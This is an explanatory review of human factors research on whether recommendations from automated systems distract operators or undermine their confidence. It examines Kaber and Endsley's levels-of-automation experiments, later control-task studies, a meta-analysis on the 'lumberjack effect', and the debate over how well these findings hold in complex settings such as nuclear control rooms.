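# Distraction and self-doubt in operators who receive recommendations from automated systems

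## What does it mean for a system to guide an operator's choice?

Many automated systems advise the people who run them. A navigation device suggests a route, and a computerised procedure in a nuclear control room suggests the next step. The operator, the person responsible for the task, may accept or reject the recommendation. Since the 1990s, specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have examined how recommendations affect operators, at first in simulated control tasks and more recently with advice from AI.

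An early study by Kaber and Endsley, *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (1997), had thirty university students clear moving targets from a screen. The targets are boxes of different colours and sizes that travel at different speeds toward a deadline at the centre. The operator is rewarded for each box eliminated in time and penalised for each one that reaches the deadline. A partly eliminated box earns nothing, and there are always too many boxes to eliminate them all. Suppose the operator has just picked a fast box on the left, and the computer proposes a slow one on the right.

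A recommendation may cause two problems. The first is distraction, which is time or attention that the recommendation takes from the task itself. The operator has to read the recommendation and compare it with the box they have already picked while the other boxes keep moving. The second is self-doubt, which is a fall in the operator's confidence in their own decision after seeing a recommendation. The recommendation gives them a reason to reconsider a choice that may have been the best one available.

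A system built to help can do harm in this way because reading a recommendation takes effort every time, even when operator and computer agree, but helps only when it leads to a better choice than the operator would have made alone. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's design standard, advised against decision aids where the solution is obvious, where one alternative clearly dominates the others, or where there is too little time to act on a decision. Yet the same chapter advises that automation go no further than making recommendations in tasks with greater uncertainty and risk. Designers who follow that advice will give operators recommendations in the tasks where a wrong choice has serious consequences.

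### Four functions and ten levels

Kaber and Endsley split a control task into four functions to describe what a system does for an operator. Monitoring is scanning the displays to perceive the state of the system. Generating is coming up with options or strategies for reaching the goal. Selecting is deciding on one of them, and implementing is carrying it out. In the box task, the operator monitors by noticing that three boxes are close to the deadline, generates by working out possible orders for eliminating them, selects one order, and implements it by eliminating the boxes.

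A level of automation is a particular division of these functions between person and computer. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, Endsley and Kaber (1999) set out ten levels intended for air traffic control, piloting, advanced manufacturing and the remote operation of machines.

| Level | Monitoring | Generating | Selecting | Implementing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
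| 1. Manual control | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| 2. Action support | Both | Person | Person | Both |
| 3. Batch processing | Both | Person | Person | Computer |
| 4. Shared control | Both | Both | Person | Both |
| 5. Decision support | Both | Both | Person | Computer |
| 6. Blended decision making | Both | Both | Both | Computer |
| 7. Rigid system | Both | Computer | Person | Computer |
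| 8. Automated decision making | Both | Both | Computer | Computer |
| 9. Supervisory control | Both | Computer | Computer | Computer |
| 10. Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer | Computer |

At levels 4 through 7, a person chooses among options that a computer has proposed. At levels 4 and 5, the operator can add options to the computer's (joint option generation) and then makes the choice alone. Level 6 also has joint option generation, but the operator and the computer share the choice. At level 7, the computer generates every option and the person picks one. The level number is therefore not a consistent measure of how much the person decides, because the operator shares the choice at level 6 but makes it alone at level 7.

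The scheme's vocabulary is still in use. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* describes a 2017 international technical report on medical electrical equipment that rates a device's autonomy by who generates, selects, executes and monitors an option. The review *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* defines "no autonomy" as the surgeon doing all four.

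It is much less certain whether the levels predict how well people will perform. In their reply to a later article by Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agree with much of his criticism of the evidence. Kaber had proposed that models of this kind, which are based on stages of human information processing, may not describe what operators do in complex systems, and that trust and teamwork also matter. All three want research to move away from constrained, artificial situations. The table is best read as a description of what an experimenter changed, without assuming that it predicts the effect of the change.

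### Options, recommendations and status information

Helping an operator select an option differs from helping them generate options, though the two are easy to confuse because both put something on the screen for the operator to consider. A recommendation names one order for clearing the boxes, which conflicts with the operator's choice if they had picked another. A list of five possible orders may take longer to read and may include a good order the operator had missed, but it does not imply that their choice is wrong.

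By this test, the level called "decision support" need not involve a recommendation, because the computer helps produce the options and the person alone selects one. The opening example belongs at level 6. In the 1999 experiment, performance fell when the person and the computer generated options jointly. That comparison concerns who produces the options, so it bears only indirectly on recommendations.

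Official definitions don't draw a clear line either. In the FAA chapter, any system that narrows the alternatives to a few or suggests a preferred one is a decision aid. The chapter also reproduces a finer scale, on which a system may offer a complete set of alternatives, narrow them to a few, suggest one, carry one out if the user approves, or carry one out unless the user vetoes it within a limited time. An operator who disagrees has more to do at each step along that scale. A complete set of alternatives gives the operator nothing to disagree with, but by the last step the operator must object before the time runs out to stop the action.

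Status information describes the situation without advising the operator what to do. The FAA chapter classes it as "information automation", which covers filtering and transforming data or attaching confidence estimates to them, and treats decision aids separately. *Guidance for Human-system Interfaces to Automatic Systems* (O'Hara, Higgins and colleagues, 2010) gives examples from nuclear power plants. An alarm system automates monitoring. A computerised support system can help assess the situation, for instance by finding the cause of an abnormality. A computer-based procedure goes further by recommending a course of action, after reading plant data and working through the logic of each step.

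The line between informing operators and advising them is not always clear. An alarm for high pressure comes close to advice if the only sensible response is to open a valve. An operator who trusts a wrong diagnosis will also choose badly, even without a recommendation. An experiment that adds a diagnosis and a recommended action together, and compares the result with no help, therefore cannot show which of them made the difference. It helps to vary the two separately. *A Tale of Two Suggestions* (Banerjee, Gombolay and Chernova, 2020) did so with 200 online participants who helped robots recover from failures. Across ten conditions, participants could receive suggested diagnoses, recommended actions or both, and the suggestions were sometimes noisy and sometimes free of errors.

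Recommendations were rare in some of the settings that first worried researchers. In *Situation Awareness & Levels of Automation*, a report on a 1999 NASA-funded project, Kaber matched the autopilot and flight-management modes of the MD-11 airliner to the ten levels of automation. Most modes were low on the scale and often helped the pilot only with implementation. Studying the higher levels required a hypothetical expert system that would generate flight plans, choose the best one, and evaluate the safety and efficiency of plans, including the pilots' own. A poor evaluation would give pilots a reason to doubt themselves, whether or not it was correct.

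### How each cost would show up in data

Distraction should appear first in decision time, measured from the moment a choice becomes possible to the moment the operator makes it. If the task continues while the operator decides, distraction should also appear in the number of tasks completed and the number missed. Kaber and Endsley counted both the targets that participants addressed and the targets that expired at the deadline. An operator may address fewer targets overall and still let few expire, by giving up easy rewards to catch urgent targets.

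None of these measures identifies distraction by itself. An operator who takes an extra second to choose might be reading the recommendation, worrying about an earlier decision, or thinking in a way that leads to a better choice. Averages can also hide the effect of a recommendation. If it slows operators who compare it with their own view and speeds up those who simply accept it, mean decision time may barely change.

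That quick acceptance is deference, which means following a recommendation without weighing it against one's own judgement. It overlaps with what the FAA chapter calls automation bias, which is using automation as a rule of thumb instead of actively seeking and processing information. The chapter distinguishes errors of omission, where the user fails to notice a problem because the automation has failed, from errors of commission, where the user accepts an automated decision without cross-checking it or despite contrary information. Deference to a wrong recommendation produces errors of commission. Deference does not require self-doubt, because an operator who has not formed a judgement cannot lose confidence in it.

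Measuring self-doubt requires a different procedure, in which the experimenter asks for a decision and a confidence rating, shows the recommendation, and then asks for both again. A drop in confidence in the first decision is direct evidence of self-doubt. A changed answer is weaker evidence, because people also switch when the recommendation points to something they overlooked, and some people doubt their answer but keep it. Without a recorded first answer, the researcher cannot distinguish people who switched from those who agreed all along or those who deferred. But asking for an answer before showing the advice makes operators form a judgement, which they might not bother to do in ordinary work.

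### When operator and system disagree

When the operator's first answer is recorded and the correct answer is known, every case falls into one of four combinations, depending on whether the operator's first answer and the system's recommendation are each right or wrong. The table illustrates these with invented counts for 100 yes-or-no decisions, in which the operator is right 80% of the time, the system is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent.

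| Operator's own decision | Recommendation | Cases in 100 | What a switch would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 72 | No disagreement, so no switch |
| Right | Wrong | 8 | **Harmful switch**: a correct decision becomes an error |
| Wrong | Right | 18 | An error becomes a correct decision |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2 | No disagreement, and the error gains support |

With more than two options, operator and system can both be wrong in different ways, and a switch then exchanges one error for another.

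A harmful switch occurs when an operator changes a correct decision to an incorrect recommended one. Suppose the operator switches in half of all disagreements with the system. Nine errors become correct decisions, four correct decisions become errors, and accuracy rises from 80 to 85 percent. A study that reported only final accuracy would show the five-point gain but not the four harmful switches. "Harmful" refers only to the result, and the switch may still have been a reasonable choice if the system is usually right.

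The same operator also kept nine wrong answers that the system would have corrected, and scored five points lower than the system would have alone. This seems to be common. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* reports that teams of a person and an AI often perform worse than the AI alone. People can therefore do worse by relying on the AI either too much or too little, and a remedy for one problem may well worsen the other.

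The box task fits this scheme badly. Nobody can clear every box, so there is no single right box to pick next, and how much harm a poor pick does depends on what expires in the meantime. Control tasks like this one are good for detecting lost time, but harmful switches are much easier to count in tasks where each question has a known answer.

### Situation awareness and workload

Another measure that recurs in these experiments is situation awareness, which is an operator's perception and understanding of the current situation and ability to predict what comes next. In the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), the experimenter freezes the simulation at random moments, asks the operator questions such as which box will reach the deadline first, and checks the answers against the true state of the simulation. Kaber and Endsley froze the simulation three times in each trial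 they set aside for this test.

The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), from 1988, is a questionnaire about how demanding a task felt. People rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own success, and researchers combine the six ratings into a workload score. Because people rate their own experience, usually after the task, researchers can learn that a whole trial was taxing but not which moment made it so. A high score also doesn't prove that advice got in the way, since an operator who cleared more boxes may simply have worked harder.

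## What did the experiment behind the claim find?

The drop in performance under joint option generation comes from an experiment with the box task. Kaber and Endsley presented it to a meeting of chemical engineers in March 1997, and the longer paper, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, appeared in the journal *Ergonomics* two years later. They were studying how the level of automation affects those three things, not whether a computer's suggestions distract operators or make them doubt themselves.

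Kaber and Endsley were concerned with "out-of-the-loop" performance, or how people perform when a machine runs a process and they only watch over it. Such operators may miss a fault, trust the machine too much, lose track of the situation, or forget how to do the job by hand. One example they give is the crash of a Northwest Airlines MD-80 at Detroit in 1987. The crew relied on an automatic system to warn them if they had set the wing flaps and slats wrongly for take-off. The system failed, the crew did not check the settings themselves, and only one person on board survived. Kaber and Endsley compared many ways of dividing work between operator and computer to see whether operators would stay more alert, and recover better from failures, if the computer took over only part of the job. They did not compare operators who received advice with operators who received none.

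### The task and the trials

The box task was based on one from Tulga and Sheridan's 1980 study of people supervising several tasks at once. As in air traffic control and piloting, operators had several goals, and the tasks competing for their attention were not equally important. Operators needed a strategy for limiting both collisions between boxes and missed deadlines.

Each of the thirty students completed four ten-minute trials. In each of two trials, the automation failed three times at random intervals, and the student had to run the task by hand for one minute each time. The other two trials contained a total of six freezes for situation awareness questions.

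In these failures, the computer stopped helping and handed control back, rather than starting to offer bad options. So the failure trials can show how quickly people take over again, but not whether they would have followed a wrong suggestion.

### Thirty people and ten levels

Kaber and Endsley do not state in their 1997 account how they assigned thirty people to ten levels of automation. Each person completed four trials, so nobody can have worked at more than four levels if the level stayed the same throughout a trial. If each person stayed at one level, each level had three people. If each person worked at two levels, with one failure trial and one freeze trial at each, each level had six people. An even split gives twelve trials per level, six of each type.

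These are small numbers for comparing one level with another. With three people per level, a standard test of two levels has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is about three standard deviations, where the standard deviation measures how much people at the same level vary. With six people per level, the difference would have to be about 1.8 standard deviations. If the analysis estimates the variation from all thirty participants, with three per level, the difference must still be about 2.4 standard deviations. Psychologists commonly call a difference of 0.8 standard deviations large.

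Comparisons between groups of levels are more sensitive. With three people per level, comparing two levels with four others means comparing six people with twelve, which is enough to detect a difference of about 1.5 standard deviations. The finding about joint option generation comes from this type of comparison. The findings about who selects the option come from comparisons of single levels, which could more easily have missed a real effect.

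Ten levels also form 45 pairs. If the levels did not differ and a researcher tested every pair at the usual 5 percent threshold, without correcting for the number of tests, about two pairs would still appear to differ. A pattern across several levels is therefore more convincing than a difference between two. The 1997 account gives its results in words, without averages or test statistics, so it shows the direction of each effect but not its size.

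### Targets addressed

Help with implementation made the most difference. Operators addressed considerably more targets than under manual control when the computer helped carry out their choices (Action Support, level 2) or carried them out alone (Batch Processing, level 3). At both levels, operators still generated and selected the options themselves.

Kaber and Endsley report that the number was lower at all four levels where the operator and the computer both proposed options (levels 4, 5, 6 and 8) than at levels 2 and 3. Some of these levels differ in more than one respect, but several pairs in the ten-level scheme differ in only one function.

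| Function that differs | Levels compared | Targets addressed |
|---|---|---|
| Generating: person alone, or person and computer | 2 with 4, and 3 with 5 | Fewer with joint generation |
| Selecting: person alone, or person and computer | 5 with 6 | No significant difference |
| Selecting: person and computer, or computer alone | 6 with 8 | No significant difference |
| Selecting: person alone, or computer alone | 7 with 9 | No significant difference |

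Comparing levels 5 and 6 is the closest the experiment comes to testing recommendations, because the only difference is that the computer takes part in the choice at level 6. If a computer's input on which option to choose distracts operators or makes them doubt themselves, they should address fewer targets at level 6. Kaber and Endsley found no significant difference. With so few people per level, they could have missed a moderate drop, but the result doesn't support the idea that recommendations were the problem.

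According to the abstract of the 1999 paper, joint generation "significantly degraded performance" compared with both the computer alone and the person alone. If joint generation had simply mixed the person's strategies with the computer's, performance should have fallen between the two. A result below both suggests that combining them itself harmed performance.

This result does not show that operators would have been better off with no help at all. The 1997 account compares joint generation with levels 2 and 3, where the computer already helped with implementation. Kaber and Endsley do not report that operators performed worse with joint generation than under manual control, and operators missed more targets under manual control than at any of the other nine levels.

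### Targets missed

The results for joint generation were different when measured by the number of targets that expired at the deadline. Fewer targets tended to expire as the level of automation rose. The fewest expired at Rigid System (level 7), where the computer generates all the options and the person picks one, and at Automated Decision Making (level 8), where both generate options and the computer picks. Kaber and Endsley attribute the reduction in overlooked targets to joint planning by the person and the computer.

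At level 8, operators addressed fewer targets than at levels 2 and 3 but missed very few. This seems contradictory, since a box that nobody clears should eventually expire. However, "addressed" may include boxes that an operator started on but did not finish, in which case an operator could address fewer boxes and also miss fewer. For example, if twenty boxes appear, an operator who starts on fifteen but finishes only ten lets ten expire, while one who starts on twelve and finishes them all lets eight expire.

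The supply of boxes could produce the same pattern. If a new box appears only when an old one leaves the screen, an operator who clears boxes quickly will face more of them and have more chances to miss one. A slower operator who always deals with the most urgent box could then have low counts of both kinds. Collisions complicate this further if they remove boxes from the screen. The 1997 account does not define "addressed" or describe how boxes arrive in enough detail to show which of these happened.

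Whether joint generation made performance worse therefore depends partly on what counts as good performance. An operator might accept lower output in a task where each completed item earns a little but a missed one can cause an accident. The results in the 1997 account do not include a net score, which would have shown which effect was larger given the experiment's rewards for eliminations and penalties for expirations.

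### Recovery, understanding and workload

When the automation failed, operators recovered best if they had been taking part in implementation, for example by picking targets one at a time. They took longer to regain control, and addressed fewer targets while working by hand, if they had been at one of the two levels that required them to queue targets in advance, Batch Processing (level 3) and Automated Decision Making (level 8). In normal operation, though, Batch Processing had been one of the two best levels for the number of targets addressed.

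Of the situation awareness questions, only those on comprehension, such as which tasks had priority and how far along they were, showed significant differences. Operators understood the task better at levels 6, 8, 9 and 10, where the computer shared the selection or did it alone, than at the other automated levels or under manual control.

Kaber and Endsley suggest that operators at the weaker levels may have had less time to perceive the targets because they had to select and monitor as well as generate strategies. The results only partly fit this explanation. Generating strategies cannot explain the pattern, because comprehension was also relatively poor at level 7, where the computer generates every option. Monitoring cannot explain it either, because person and computer share it at every level from 2 to 9. That leaves selection as the likely burden. But if operators had too little time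 to perceive the targets, they should have scored lower on the perception questions, and those scores did not differ significantly between levels.

According to the 1999 abstract, operators had a lower workload and better situation awareness when the computer took over the selection of options, although performance improved only slightly. This makes the experiment hard to cite as evidence against recommendations. Operators also understood the task better at level 6, where the computer had a say in the choice, than at level 5, where they chose alone. However, most of the levels behind the abstract's result relieved operators of the choice rather than advising them on it. At levels 8, 9 and 10, the operator has no choice left to make.

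### What distracted the operators?

Kaber and Endsley use the word "distracted" only once, about operators at the levels of automation that let people plan ahead. Operators who had queued a series of targets were thinking about those targets and responded slowly when the automation failed. They were distracted by future tasks, not by reading a recommendation.

Neither the 1997 account nor the abstract of the 1999 paper mentions self-doubt. The measures they describe are counts of targets, recovery after failures, answers to questions during freezes, and workload. None of these would have revealed self-doubt, and none isolates distraction by the computer's options, so it is an inference that either one caused operators to address fewer targets.

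The finding about queues later appeared in general guidance on AI. The National Academy of Sciences' *Human-AI Teaming* (2021) reproduces a table from a 2017 article by Endsley that associates queuing tasks in advance with lower situation awareness and significant out-of-the-loop problems. The committee applied this to AI systems that accept broad instructions, such as a goal or a preset "play", because these systems also queue tasks. It warned that people may then be less likely to notice when they need to step in.

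The 1997 results support the warning about stepping in better than the one about situation awareness. Recovery was poor at both levels that required queuing. Comprehension was poor at Batch Processing but relatively good at Automated Decision Making, so queuing did not always go with a weaker understanding of the task. People can know which tasks have priority and still be slow to take over when the computer stops.

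### Why might joint option generation slow people down?

Kaber and Endsley tentatively attribute the drop in targets addressed to giving operators the job of generating options, "possibly causing task overload". That job alone cannot fully explain the drop, because operators also had it at levels 2 and 3, where they did it without the computer's help and addressed more targets. For overload to explain the drop, sharing the job must be harder than doing it alone. This is possible if operators kept devising their own strategies and also had to keep up with the computer's.

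Some results count against overload as the cause. Overload should have led operators to report a higher workload at the levels with joint generation and to miss more targets as the pressure grew, but level 8 had some of the fewest misses. Relief from other work should also have restored much of the lost performance, but according to the 1999 abstract, automating the selection of options reduced workload and improved performance only slightly. A related experiment with thirty people also weakens the link between workload and performance. In Kaber's 1996 dissertation, *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance*, the level of automation had little influence on workload but accounted for a significant part of the variation in performance on the main task.

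Poor options from the computer seem unlikely to explain the result on their own. Operators who followed poor options would have wasted time on the wrong boxes, and those who checked them would have gained nothing from the effort. But poor options should do most harm when the operator has no others, and the 1999 abstract reports better performance when the computer generated the options alone than when the operator and computer generated them jointly. The low number of misses at level 7, where every option came from the computer, also suggests that its options were at least good at preventing expirations. Poor options could still have contributed if operators found it hard to tell which of the computer's suggestions were worth following.

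A more mundane possibility is that joint generation required more steps at the controls. An operator might have had to call up the computer's list, add an option to it, and confirm the result. Each step takes time whether or not the operator reads or believes what is on the list. This would explain why joint generation did worse than either the person or the computer alone, since only joint generation requires the operator to work with two sets of options. If so, a better interface would remove most of the drop in performance. An experimenter could test this by having operators go through the same steps with an empty list and checking whether they still addressed fewer targets.

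Distraction by the content of the options would produce much the same totals. Operators would take longer over each choice because they were reading and comparing options, leaving less time to clear boxes. The empty list would distinguish this explanation from the one about extra steps, because it requires the same actions but gives operators nothing to read. If reading was the problem, longer lists should also take more time than short ones, even when both require the same number of key presses.

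Self-doubt fits the results least well. It should do most harm when the operator makes or shares the choice after seeing the computer's options, and little when the computer chooses. At level 8 the computer chooses, so operators who doubt their own option have no decision to dwell on or reverse. But operators at level 8 addressed fewer targets than those at levels 2 and 3, and did not differ significantly from those at level 6. Similarly, the comparison of levels 7 and 9 found no significant difference between having the person and having the computer choose from the computer's options.

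The most likely explanation is that operators lost time reading a second set of options or working the controls to handle it. That would be distraction in the broad sense, but it would be caused by a list of possibilities rather than a recommendation.

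## Have later control-task experiments found the same cost?

Later experiments have mostly not found the same cost. Operators usually did better with help in deciding than without it, as long as the help was correct. Some results suggest that help with deciding is less useful than other kinds of help, and many operators make errors when an aid they have come to rely on is wrong. But few of these experiments repeat the comparison behind the 1999 finding that performance was worse when operator and computer generated options together than when either did so alone.

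### Follow-ups by the same researchers

In *The effects of level of automation and adaptive automation on human performance*, Kaber and Endsley (2004) combined the levels of automation with adaptive automation, in which control passes back and forth between person and computer during a task. The experiment appears to be the one in Kaber's 1996 dissertation, since the main findings match. Thirty people ran a control simulation while also watching a gauge. They worked at five of the ten levels, with the computer's help on for anywhere from none to all of the time.

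*The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance* reports the best overall performance at Batch Processing, where the person generates and selects the options alone and the computer carries them out. At two of the other levels, Shared Control and Blended Decision Making, the person and the computer generate options together, so the result fits the earlier finding. The support is weak, though, because the operator also does part of the implementation at Shared Control, and the computer also takes part in the choice at Blended Decision Making. Batch Processing was also not the best level when the automation stayed on the whole time, the condition most like the 1999 experiment.

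In 2000, Kaber, Onal and Endsley reported an experiment that tested five levels of automation, with ten people controlling a simulated robot that handled plutonium containers. As the level rose, operators performed somewhat better in normal operation and had a lower workload, but they had poorer situation awareness and did worse when the automation failed. Because this trend is across all five levels, it does not show how operators did at the Decision Support level, where they chose between their own plan and the computer's, compared with planning alone.

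### Simulated air traffic control

Kaber, Prinzel and colleagues (2002), in *Workload-Matched Adaptive Automation Support of Air Traffic Controller Information Processing Stages*, studied help with deciding separately from other kinds of help. Forty students took part, in five groups of eight. Aircraft moved toward an airport at the centre of a radar screen, and the operator had to clear each one for landing before it arrived or collided with another. The operator searched for aircraft by moving a window that showed only a small part of the screen at a time. Clearing an aircraft took two clicks and at least 30 seconds, and an operator could have several clearances in progress at once.

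One group worked without help. In the other four, the computer helped with one part of the task:

- **Acquiring information:** it moved the window around the screen to find aircraft.
- **Analysing information:** it listed every aircraft in random order, with details such as speed, distance and risk of collision.
- **Deciding:** it listed the aircraft in order of priority, starting with those on a collision course and then those closest to the airport.
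- **Implementing:** it issued the clearance after a single click.

The priority list amounts to a recommendation about which aircraft to clear next. Operators also had to correct a drifting pointer on a gauge, and the experimenter switched the help on, without warning, only when an operator's performance on the gauge fell well below their training average. Operators in the deciding group therefore had a new list to read when they were already struggling.

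Kaber and colleagues concluded that people adapt better to this kind of automation when it helps them acquire information or implement actions than when it helps them analyse or decide. They also found support for adaptive automation over fully manual control. Clamann (2003) obtained a similar result with forty people and the same kind of task in *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation*. While the automation was on, operators performed significantly better when it helped them acquire information than when it helped them decide.

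The 2002 comparison was uneven, so its result may not show that advice gets in the way. Kaber and colleagues put six aircraft on the screen for the groups with help in analysing or deciding, and five for the groups with help in acquiring information or implementing. They chose six because people in pilot tests who had help with analysing or deciding could clear every aircraft when there were only five. The main measure was the percentage of aircraft cleared, so the extra aircraft made the test harder for the deciding group.

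The priority list also left out the speed, distance and risk of collision that an operator would need in order to check the ranking. An operator who wondered why an aircraft came first had to find it through the window and judge for themselves. Some of the disadvantage may therefore come from the lack of reasons rather than from the advice itself.

Clamann also tested a different kind of recommendation, in which the computer suggested switching the automation on and the operator had to accept. In another trial, the computer imposed the automation. Clamann expected the extra step to hurt performance when the automation helped with analysing or deciding. There was no sign of this, and operators did better overall during automated periods when the computer had suggested the switch. The suggestion gave operators one more thing to respond to at a busy moment, but it also warned them that the display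 was about to change, which may have helped more than the extra step hurt.

### Diagnosing faults with an aid

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, found much larger benefits. They had 56 engineering students supervise a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When an alarm came on, the operator had to work out which of nine faults had occurred and order the right repair. The repair took a minute, during which the operator had to keep the affected system stable by hand. Operators also had two small side tasks. They had trained on the system for four and a half hours on an earlier day.

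The experiment had four groups of fourteen. One had no aid. A second received a diagnosis of each fault, and a third received the diagnosis with a list of recommended actions. For the fourth group, the aid also carried out the actions once the operator confirmed them. Everyone worked through five 40-minute blocks, and the aids were available only in the middle three.

In the first block, before any group had an aid, the groups ordered the right repair at the first attempt for 81 to 87 percent of faults. With an aid this rose to about 100 percent, while the group without one averaged 91 percent over the same blocks. Aided operators also found faults faster, averaging 28.3 seconds with a diagnosis alone, 28.5 seconds with recommended actions as well, and 20.9 seconds when the aid carried out the actions.

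The first two times suggest that adding recommendations to a diagnosis did not slow operators down. However, the recommended actions were for managing the fault, so operators could leave most of the reading until after they had ordered the repair. The diagnosis was also close to a recommendation, because it determined which repair to order. It is more telling that all three aided groups had a diagnosis to read and check but were still faster than operators who had nothing to read.

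The aids were correct for eighteen faults in a row and then gave a wrong diagnosis. Of the 42 operators with an aid, 18 followed the wrong diagnosis. Without an aid, 13 of 14 operators identified the same fault correctly. The share who followed the wrong diagnosis was 43 percent when the aid gave only a diagnosis, 50 percent when it also recommended actions and 36 percent when it carried out the actions, but these differences were not significant.

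Carelessness explains only part of this. Eleven of the 18 had opened every reading they needed to see that the diagnosis was wrong. Operators who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had on earlier faults, while those who missed it spent the same time as usual. Manzey and colleagues suspected that some operators had looked at the readings without taking them in. After a second experiment, with 88 students, they concluded that this is one reason people follow wrong advice, along with checking too little and discounting what they find.

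This looks more like deference than self-doubt, although nobody recorded the operators' own answers before they saw the diagnosis.

These numbers also allow a rough estimate of how accurate an aid must be to help. Suppose operators make no mistakes when the aid is right, follow it 43 percent of the time when it is wrong, and otherwise find the fault themselves. Operators without an aid get about 9 percent of faults wrong, so the aid would improve accuracy unless it was wrong about more than one fault in five. The real threshold would probably be different, because operators rely less on an aid once they have seen it fail.

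### Why did the aids help here?

The gains in the life-support task don't contradict the 1999 result, because the two experiments made different comparisons. Manzey and colleagues compared operators who had an aid with operators who had none. The drop in the 1999 box task came from sharing the job of generating options, and even in that task operators missed the most targets when they had no help.

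The tasks also differ in how much work the advice can save. An operator diagnosing a fault unaided has to open several readings and work out what they mean together, so a one-line diagnosis saves a good deal of effort. Even an operator who checks the diagnosis needs to open only two to four readings for most faults, and knows which ones to look for. Choosing the next box takes little more than a glance, so reading a list of options can easily take longer than choosing without one.

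Time pressure alone is unlikely to explain the difference, because operators in the life-support task were also under time pressure, with a counter on the screen and oxygen drifting out of range. Time pressure also makes quick advice more valuable, even though it makes slow advice more harmful.

The quality of the help probably mattered too. Each fault had one correct diagnosis, and the aid was right eighteen times in a row. The box task had no single right box to pick next, so operators could not easily learn whether the computer's options were better than their own. They had reason to keep generating their own options and reading the computer's.

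An experiment could separate these explanations by varying how hard the decision is and how often the aid is right within a single task. If the effect depends on how much work the aid saves, even a perfect aid should slow people down on easy decisions.

### Eighteen experiments pooled

A meta-analysis from 2014 combined 18 experiments, including the 1999 study, the three by Kaber and Endsley's group and Manzey's.

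Those three are the follow-ups from 2000 and 2004 and a 1995 experiment by Endsley and Kiris. The pool does not include the air traffic experiments. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend the meta-analysis, which three of them helped to write. They call its main finding the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder. The finding is that more automation improves performance while the automation works but worsens performance when the automation fails.

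Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the meta-analysis used ranks. It ranked the conditions in each experiment once by degree of automation and once by how well people performed, treating performance as tied when the difference was not significant. A rank correlation of +1 means that performance improved with each increase in automation, and −1 means that it worsened with each increase.

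| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance in normal operation | 16 | +0.51 |
| Manual performance after the automation broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as rated by operators | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The degree of automation and performance in normal operation were positively correlated in twelve of the sixteen experiments, uncorrelated in three and negatively correlated in one. In a study of simulated robotic arms, later published as *Stages and Levels of Automation in Support of Space Teleoperations*, more automation had the strongest possible correlation with better performance in normal operation, lower workload and poorer situation awareness. The pool has no figure from that study for manual performance after a breakdown, so the study's data there cover only part of the lumberjack effect.

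These correlations show the direction of an effect, not its size. In an experiment with two conditions, any significant difference produces a correlation of +1 or −1, however small the difference. If an experiment was too small to detect a real effect, that effect counts as zero.

The meta-analysis also cannot isolate the effect of recommendations, because "more automation" may mean either that the computer recommends an action or that it carries one out. For example, the 1999 experiment enters the pool as a clear success for automation, with a correlation of +0.64 for normal performance, even though joint option generation made performance worse. Its correlation of +0.80 for workload is also hard to reconcile with its abstract, which reports lower workload when the computer took over the selection of options.

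A further, more relevant analysis covered the six experiments that compared help with understanding the situation to help with choosing or carrying out an action. The correlation was +0.68 for normal performance and −0.90 for manual performance after a breakdown. These correlations are the basis for the claim that the risks of automation rise sharply once a system starts to help with choosing actions.

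There is little evidence for that claim. Only two of the six experiments have a correlation for performance after a breakdown, and Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch ran both. In their life-support experiment, operators who had received recommendations managed faults by hand better in the last block than in the first, as did those who had received only a diagnosis. Only the group whose aid had carried out the actions did not improve. The loss of skill in that experiment therefore came from handing those actions to the aid, and recommendations did no measurable harm.

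### Do the results hold outside the laboratory?

Most participants in the pooled experiments were students. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), Jamieson and Skraaning examined the four experiments with non-student participants and added one of their own. They found little sign of a consistent pattern.

| Participants | Normal performance | Situation awareness |
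|---|---|---|
| Military personnel, outside their own expertise | −0.82 | 0 |
| Active-duty military personnel, in futuristic scenarios | 0 | 0 |
| Air traffic controllers | 0 | 0 |
| Airline pilots | +1 | Not measured |
| Licensed nuclear plant operators | 0 | +1 |

Jamieson and Skraaning accept that the levels may predict performance in simple settings. They object to using them to design complex systems, where several automatic devices work at once and no single level describes the combination. They cite a report to the FAA, which found that several airlines had based policies on a strict hierarchy of levels but later dropped it because pilots combine autopilot features in ways that don't form a hierarchy. At a 2014 workshop on automated drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone in the audience found the levels useful, and nobody did.

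Five experiments are too few to establish that the levels fail in complex settings, especially since an experiment that finds no effect may simply have been too small to detect one. But they do show how little anyone knew about experienced operators. This gap matters in practice because, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) acknowledged in a 2022 report, much of the basis for its human factors guidance came from research in other fields, such as aviation and defence, and only a limited amount from experiments in a nuclear setting.

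*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports the nuclear experiment in full. Licensed operators worked in a full-scale control room simulator, with a computerised system that helped them run test procedures on the plant's pressure relief system. The researchers compared manual procedures with three degrees of automation. More automation did not make operators worse at dealing with a valve that failed to close, and their situation awareness scores went up. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model has little to offer designers of complex systems.

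Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment had not tested the model. Their main objection was that the valve failed but the computerised procedures kept working, whereas the lumberjack effect concerns failures of the aid itself. They also pointed out that the experiment did not measure routine performance, although Jamieson and Skraaning's earlier comment had listed what seems to be the same experiment with a zero for routine performance. To answer the awareness questions, operators had to say which readings were important, which they could do from general knowledge of the plant without knowing the current values. With eight crews in each condition, the experiment may also have been too small to detect a difference. The operators' own ratings did suggest that they felt more out of the loop as automation increased.

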